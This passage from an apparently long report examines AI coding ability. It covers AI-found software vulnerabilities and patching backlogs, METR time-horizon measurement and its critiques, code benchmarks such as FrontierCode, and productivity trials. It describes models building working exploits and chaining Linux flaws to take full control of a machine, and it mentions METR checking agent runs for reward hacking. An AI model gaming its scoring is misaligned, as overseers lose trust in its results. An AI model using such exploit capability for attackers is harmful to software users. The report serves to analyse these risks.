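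He also named tests outside the companies. He would be convinced if developers produced a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. It would also have been "a big shift" if a general assistant had arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. He would not count high running costs against such an agent, because he expects them to fall.

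Kapoor and Narayanan plan to keep giving agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. If expert reviewers began to accept the results, the objection about judgment would be much weaker, though limits on compute and real-world data could remain. Chan and colleagues recommend collecting records of how researchers spend their time, which would test the Amdahl argument more directly. In the example above, coding shrinks to 1.6 hours out of 25.6, so non-coding work grows from 60% of the researcher's working time to 94%. If researchers with very fast agents still spend 40% of their time on coding, they have found more coding worth doing, and the speed-up is not limited to 1.67 times.

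## Three views of what AI coding ability does to software security

AI speeds up some parts of security work far more than others, as it does in research. A model can find a possible flaw in minutes, but people still have to check the report, test a fix and get users to install it. Some security specialists expect this imbalance to cause a few dangerous years. Others think AI will favour defenders once they have fixed the old flaws. A third, more sceptical group thinks most of the new findings matter little.

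### A dangerous period while repairs catch up

Anthropic acted on this fear in April 2026 by giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that few people used to have the expertise to find and exploit software flaws, and that AI had sharply cut the cost, effort and skill required. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times.

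Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It also lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore offered early access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could then start repairing the most important systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

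*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

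The UK's AI Security Institute concluded from its tests that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems.

The cost of checking findings has not fallen as fast as the cost of producing them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take one engineer 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks, and cost $128,000, excluding any fixes. A sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings the scan rated high severity, and could use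 a model to sort them, but reviewing those at the same pace would still take 500 hours.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and Barath Raghavan argue that the danger depends on the system. Phones, browsers and major internet services can receive updates quickly. Owners rarely update fridges or industrial equipment, and sometimes can't. In large cloud systems made of thousands of interacting services, even confirming that a reported flaw is real can be hard. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting unpatchable systems behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls, and warn of perhaps "a few years of constant hacks".

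*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) collects similar warnings from others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a wave of patches, and Sandra Joyce of Google warned the US Congress of "a deluge of vulnerabilities". In November, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reportedly said there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

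Installing patches in a hurry can also break things. After outages at Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator in mid-November, Hendrix and Faler cited reports that attributed them to rushed patching. Schneier disagreed in *Don't Blame Cyberattacks for Recent Outages* (2026), calling the incidents unrelated and saying they did not seem to result from AI. Until the organisations publish the causes, the outages are weak evidence that rushed patching breaks things.

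### Doubts about limiting access

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier accepts that the danger is real but doubts Anthropic's account of its motives. He points out that Mythos was very expensive to run, that Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release, and that hinting at dangerous capabilities could raise the company's valuation. The AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was similarly capable, and the security company AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

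If rival models were that good, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped. But that would strengthen the case for a dangerous period, because attackers would already have had capable tools. It also matters which ability the comparison covers, since reproducing a known finding is easier than searching a large program with no hint of where to look, and finding a flaw is a different task from building the exploit that most concerned Anthropic.

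Anthropic widened access but kept it restricted. It added about 150 organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it introduced three access tiers for security professionals who pass its checks. By July, Schneier was arguing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that governments should shift from trying to control such models to improving defences.

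### Why defenders may win in the end

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the most confident that defenders will win. Its team used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, then fixed them all in one release. "The defects are finite," Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered*, "and we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." Zero-days are flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to protect the whole program. Automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could therefore spend months of expert work on a single flaw, but no defender could do that much work on every part of a browser. Once a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, defenders can search everything.

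A simple calculation shows how thorough defenders have to be. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. If nobody has repaired any, the attacker is 99% likely to find at least one. If defenders have repaired a random 90 of them, the chance is still about 40%, and it falls to 5% only when a single flaw is left. Defenders would do better if both sides used similar tools, because the remaining flaws would be the ones those tools tend to miss. They would do worse if users had not installed the repairs.

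Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can scan new code before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy, and a repair permanently removes the flaw from every copy that receives it. Companies that keep their source code private can also have a model search it for flaws, which attackers cannot easily do. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, because anyone can read their code. The advantage may shrink, since Schneier expects in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that models will soon find flaws in a finished product without its source code.

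Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did. But fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and large projects run them continuously on open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its timing, because fuzzers mostly find crashes and do not write complete exploits.

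The number of flaws may well be finite, as Mozilla thinks, but curl gives some reason to doubt that anyone can tell when they have run out. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then ran its own system and found six flaws that received CVE entries. AISLE sells a rival product and has an interest in this story, but Stenberg's posts support the sequence of events.

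### Why the alarm may be overstated

Patrick Garrity has tracked Anthropic's results since April for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and so benefits when customers need help deciding which vulnerabilities matter. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 CVE entries that trace back to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used only two of them. Anthropic's list of findings contains over seven times as many duplicates as repairs. Garrity accepts that AI is an effective way to find vulnerabilities, but thinks the warnings about one model went well beyond the evidence.

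His figures cover only the flaws credited to Anthropic, so they are a better test of its claims than of AI's total effect. Garrity says that the longer a flaw goes unfixed after it is found, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. Such duplicates make Anthropic's contribution look smaller. More worryingly, an attacker could also find the flaw in that time, just as two firms independently found the same PHP flaw.

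Stenberg's account is more detailed because his team checks every report. Curl runs on billions of devices, and its code is unusually well tested. In May, a Mythos scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. The others were three false alarms and an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg calls the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code whose easier bugs had already been fixed.

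The project received 45 more reports from Anthropic's free scanning service in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether such problems count as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts.

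Many of the reports describe combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to try. Stenberg does not call them worthless, because 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he says that the invented reports of earlier years have practically disappeared, and that a project cannot ignore a real flaw just because AI found it. He complains that models, though good at finding bugs, are poor at judging which ones endanger users.

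Stenberg has acted on that judgment. Since late October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public because its maintainers could no longer keep up in private. Attackers can therefore read about these flaws before a fix is out. The project had already stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg reported no emergencies or worried customers, but said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

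Serious flaws still turn up. In October, curl brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One was rated high severity, a rating the project had given to only two others since 2021. A single flaw that severe in such widely installed software can matter more than dozens of minor ones. Minor flaws can also be harmful, since attackers can combine them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

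Some officials and engineers also dislike the tone of the warnings. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recalled a speaker asking people to stop saying "vulnpocalypse" because the word was inaccurate. She added that a serious threat is harder to act on when its name makes it sound unsolvable. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

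### What they agree on

These people disagree less than their headlines suggest. They all accept that AI is good at finding real flaws. Mozilla and Stenberg both say that it has found only familiar kinds of flaw, so existing ways of fixing them still apply. Stenberg also shares the fear about the near term, writing in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that it is "probably a good time for the bad guys", who can find the same problems before projects have the time and people to fix them. He adds that users will probably take even longer to update.

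Anthropic and Schneier expect a dangerous period, and eventually an advantage for defenders. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agreed with Mozilla's announcement that defenders could win, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla met that condition with a full-time security team and a browser that can update itself. The condition is harder to meet for the many open-source projects that have only a few overworked volunteers, and for factories, which may run the same equipment for decades.

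### Where they part

How long the danger lasts depends mostly on how quickly flaws are repaired. Mozilla's experience suggests that a determined team can catch up within months. Garrity thinks the small number of recorded fixes shows that Anthropic's project is failing, while someone worried about attacks would see the same backlog as flaws that attackers could exploit. Both would agree that finding more flaws does little good if nobody repairs them. Schneier is unsure how quickly AI will learn to write reliable patches, since repairing a flaw often requires a broader understanding of the program than finding it. Large organisations also test updates before installing them, so a faster patch from the vendor removes only part of the delay.

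They also differ on how much attackers will use the flaws that AI finds. Garrity's low count of known attacks suggests that few of these flaws are worth exploiting. But his count leaves out attacks that nobody has detected and flaws that attackers found with their own models and never reported. An attacker can also use one flaw in a common component against thousands of targets, so the share of flaws that attackers use may stay tiny while the damage grows. A better test would be whether break-ins become more common, and whether they rely on software flaws or on older methods such as stolen passwords.

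In the long run, the quality of new code may matter more than either. Mozilla's argument that defects are finite works for a program that stays the same, but developers keep adding code. Suppose a program gains ten flaws a year and its maintainers remove half of the existing ones each year. The total settles at 20. If AI doubles the amount of new code and the rate of flaws per line stays the same, the total settles at 40, unless the maintainers remove a larger share.

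Mozilla also warns, in a footnote, that greater use of AI in development could make programs too complex for people to understand. Bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. Schneier says that the small custom programs people now generate with AI are usually full of vulnerabilities, but he expects models to learn to write safer code. Stenberg already uses AI to check new code, and says that automated reviewers regularly catch mistakes before curl accepts a change.

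## How fast coding ability is improving on tests

The harder the programming jobs AI can finish, the more it can speed up research and help attackers and defenders. Most coding tests score a model as a percentage, which means little to anyone who does not know the test and stops being useful once the best models approach 100%. METR's time horizon instead measures a model's ability by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can finish.

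### Turning human hours into a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), which started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others were software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

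Skilled people then did the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

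Next, an agent attempts every task, six times each in METR's current practice, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking. For each agent, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty. At a 50% chance of success, the left side of the formula is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

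At an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Its chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Because the chance of success falls so gradually with task length, a user who wants much more reliability has to give the model much shorter tasks. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

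The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% one. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) explains that only two numbers describe the whole fitted curve, so if a new model improves only on the longest tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task. A February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error in the 80% horizons at about a factor of ten.

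A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses an agent repeatedly for one kind of job may therefore find it much more or less dependable than its horizon suggests.

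### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In the March 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024 onward. By extending that trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Models soon began to get too good for the tasks to measure reliably. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. An agent that completes nearly all of them would get similar results whether it was slightly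 or far better than the hardest ones require.

METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, though they remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

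Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for doubling every seven months. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had already estimated tenfold annual growth and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November result shows no slowdown yet. If the new rate held, horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working month in about nine and a half months, by September 2027.

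The first and last points of the record give a slightly slower rate. Growth from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, one hour would have become about 47 hours. Part of the gap comes from rounding. If the starting point is 50 minutes instead of an hour, the growth is 32-fold, which is five doublings, or one every four months.

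The rest could come from slower progress early on. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days, or 4.4 months, in the first part of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Ten months of doubling every 4.4 months, followed by ten months of doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 33-fold growth, close to the observed figure. The match is only rough, because the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks and both have wide margins of error.

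Even people who follow these measurements closely have found them hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's figure for November was close to her original forecast, although on a harder set of tasks.

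### Tidy tasks and messy work

*Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, objects to people sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, because the tasks are unlike real work. METR agrees that the tasks differ from real work. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier decisions. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program cannot score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

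Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much messiness matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time much. A program could score even the messiest tasks, so the result may not extend to work that a program can't score.

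METR also tested agents on a few real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied, a task with a 27-hour horizon would take an experienced maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The sample was small, but it shows that the measured horizon depends heavily on whom METR times.

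METR responds to doubts about its tasks partly by pointing to benchmarks in other fields, where it found similar exponential trends at different levels. The critic in Transformer replies that those benchmarks have many of the same faults. Many of their task times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. The agreement between them therefore supports METR's trend less strongly than it seems to.

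Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more direct comparison using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. OpenAI's would therefore be about 12 minutes.

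The benchmark horizons in these ratios are Naam's conversions of scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, not METR measurements. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is about as long as METR's best 50% horizon for public models in November. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. METR made sure that a person had completed each task in its original set, but nobody screens everyday work this way. If a fifth of requests were impossible, an agent that completed all the others would still succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks.

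Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. This challenges the trend more seriously than an error that made every horizon too long by the same factor, which would not change the growth rate. But the evidence covers one company over a few months, and staff may have started giving agents harder work during that time.

### How much the human times matter

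METR lacks good data on how long humans take to complete many of its tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human timing, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate. Long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, rely on such estimates more often. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

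Better measurements of how long tasks take people are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. If AI time horizons grow tenfold a year and METR keeps the same number of tasks and attempts, the cost of these measurements will also grow about tenfold a year.

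*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each task's length as exact, whereas the reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times when calculating the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

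Multiplying every human time by 2.3 also multiplies every model's horizon by 2.3. This moves the line on the chart up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. At the current pace, an error of this size in the human times would change when models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

METR also introduces a bias by averaging only the times of successful attempts. In the March 2025 study, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer kinds of task succeeded. People who failed or gave up would probably have needed more time, so the recorded task lengths are too short. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

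An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR measured, and horizons would be growing faster than it reports. Growth would be slower than reported if expert time estimates for the longest tasks are too high.

METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The result at any one length therefore depends heavily on which few kinds of task were included. The choice of method matters more as models become able to do the longest tasks. When METR corrected a statistical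 mistake in March 2026, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models fell by less.

### Whether a doubling always means the same

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small gain in score may mean a large gain in useful ability or hardly any. This makes it hard to say whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

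METR measures tasks in human hours, but Nguyen and Fithian show that equal steps in human time are not equally difficult for AI. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which of 26 AI systems had solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

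Nguyen and Fithian built a curve that allows for this flat stretch, and it predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than the standard method did. The largest changes were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so part of the growth in that period came from moving to tasks that were longer but not much harder. Current models have horizons far beyond that range. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted a direct estimate of each system's ability instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart after rescaling. They accept the exponential growth in METR's data, but warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again on tasks longer than 30 hours.

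Measuring tasks by how long they take people is still useful for a manager deciding what to hand to an agent, even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. But the measured rate of growth depends heavily on how reliable a model is required to be. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months over the same period by METR's measure, which requires a 50% success rate.

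Forecasts are even more uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results, which matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has seen no slowdown since. These findings support the estimated rate of past growth more strongly than any predicted date for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks.

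### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Other benchmarks grade code changes to real projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, gives a model a problem reported in an open-source project and grades its fix with hidden tests. AI developers routinely reported scores on it when they announced new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that the company audited rejected correct solutions (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

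Those two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A test that requires a particular function name not mentioned in the instructions fails a model that solves the problem another way. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the right name and pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore reflect memorization rather than an improvement in programming ability. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

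Projects also require more of a patch than passing tests. In March 2026, METR published a review of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the maintainers rejected about half, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If a model passes the tests on 70% of problems and maintainers would reject half of those patches, its work is acceptable on only 35% of problems. A rejected patch can still be a useful first draft, since human contributors also often revise theirs after a first review. If the share that maintainers reject stays about the same, test scores still show how fast models are improving, but they overstate how much of the models' work is ready to merge.

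FrontierCode grades solutions by the standards of the people who maintain the code. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They set blocking criteria, which a solution must meet for them to accept it, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. The rest get a weighted score based on factors such as style, the quality of their tests and whether they avoid unnecessary changes. On the 50 hardest tasks in the first version, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%.

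Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, raised the standard again. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of a program, a thorough agent also finds and fixes the same bug in a closely related part.

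FrontierCode's instructions are also much less detailed than those in many tests. Cognition contrasts them with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to build a faster version of part of a program for analysing networks. The prompt specifies which features to leave out, how to treat unusual inputs and how the hidden checker will measure speed. In FrontierCode, the agent has to work such things out from a short request and the existing code, as a new contributor would.

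The table shows how five models did on two versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The gaps between models are wider on the stricter test. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 percentage points on version 1.1 and leads by nearly 28 points on version 2.0. Models that look almost equal on easier tasks can therefore differ a lot in how often their work is ready to merge.

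A score of 45.5% combines zeros for failures with partial marks for everything else, so it is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than that of real projects. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project had merged, and in one case an agent auditing the benchmark found a security vulnerability in the project's own version. Cognition has changed the tasks with each release, so the scores can't yet be used to measure progress over time.

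### Looking for a break in the trend

Faster doubling could be a lasting change or a run of good models. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a lasting change using four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

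The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. This method guards against choosing a complicated curve that matches the past but predicts badly. They also checked whether dropping individual results would change which curve ranked first.

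On the three measures where progress sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate of growth. The cause is also uncertain, because at about the same time developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing on each answer.

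METR's horizon is one of the three measures, so the test is not fully independent evidence for METR's trend. But the index and the mathematics score use other tests, and they show the same break.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best, though on limited early data. That result fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation for why horizons had grown, which credited better reasoning, better use of tools and a greater ability to recover from mistakes. WeirdML V2 allows no external tools and only five attempts, so it leaves little room for the last two gains. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from agents getting better at running and correcting their code, rather than at writing it correctly the first time.

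## Do better test scores mean more finished software?

Benchmarks measure how well an agent does a task that someone has already chosen and described, but a company paying for agents wants to know whether its programmers finish more software. Researchers have studied this using randomised trials, company records and data from GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a doubling of output, partly because the tools improved between studies and partly because the studies counted different things.

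### When AI made experienced programmers slower

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but according to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

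Random assignment means the slowdown can't be due to developers saving AI for their hardest work. But the trial covered only 16 people, who knew their projects very well and used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because many reports of large speed-ups, including those from Anthropic's staff, are people's own estimates. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

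METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment even harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI. Some worked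 on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few of the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each. The overall saving is about 30%, but if the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the measured saving is 4%.

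### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

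To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so AI's total effect was to multiply output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

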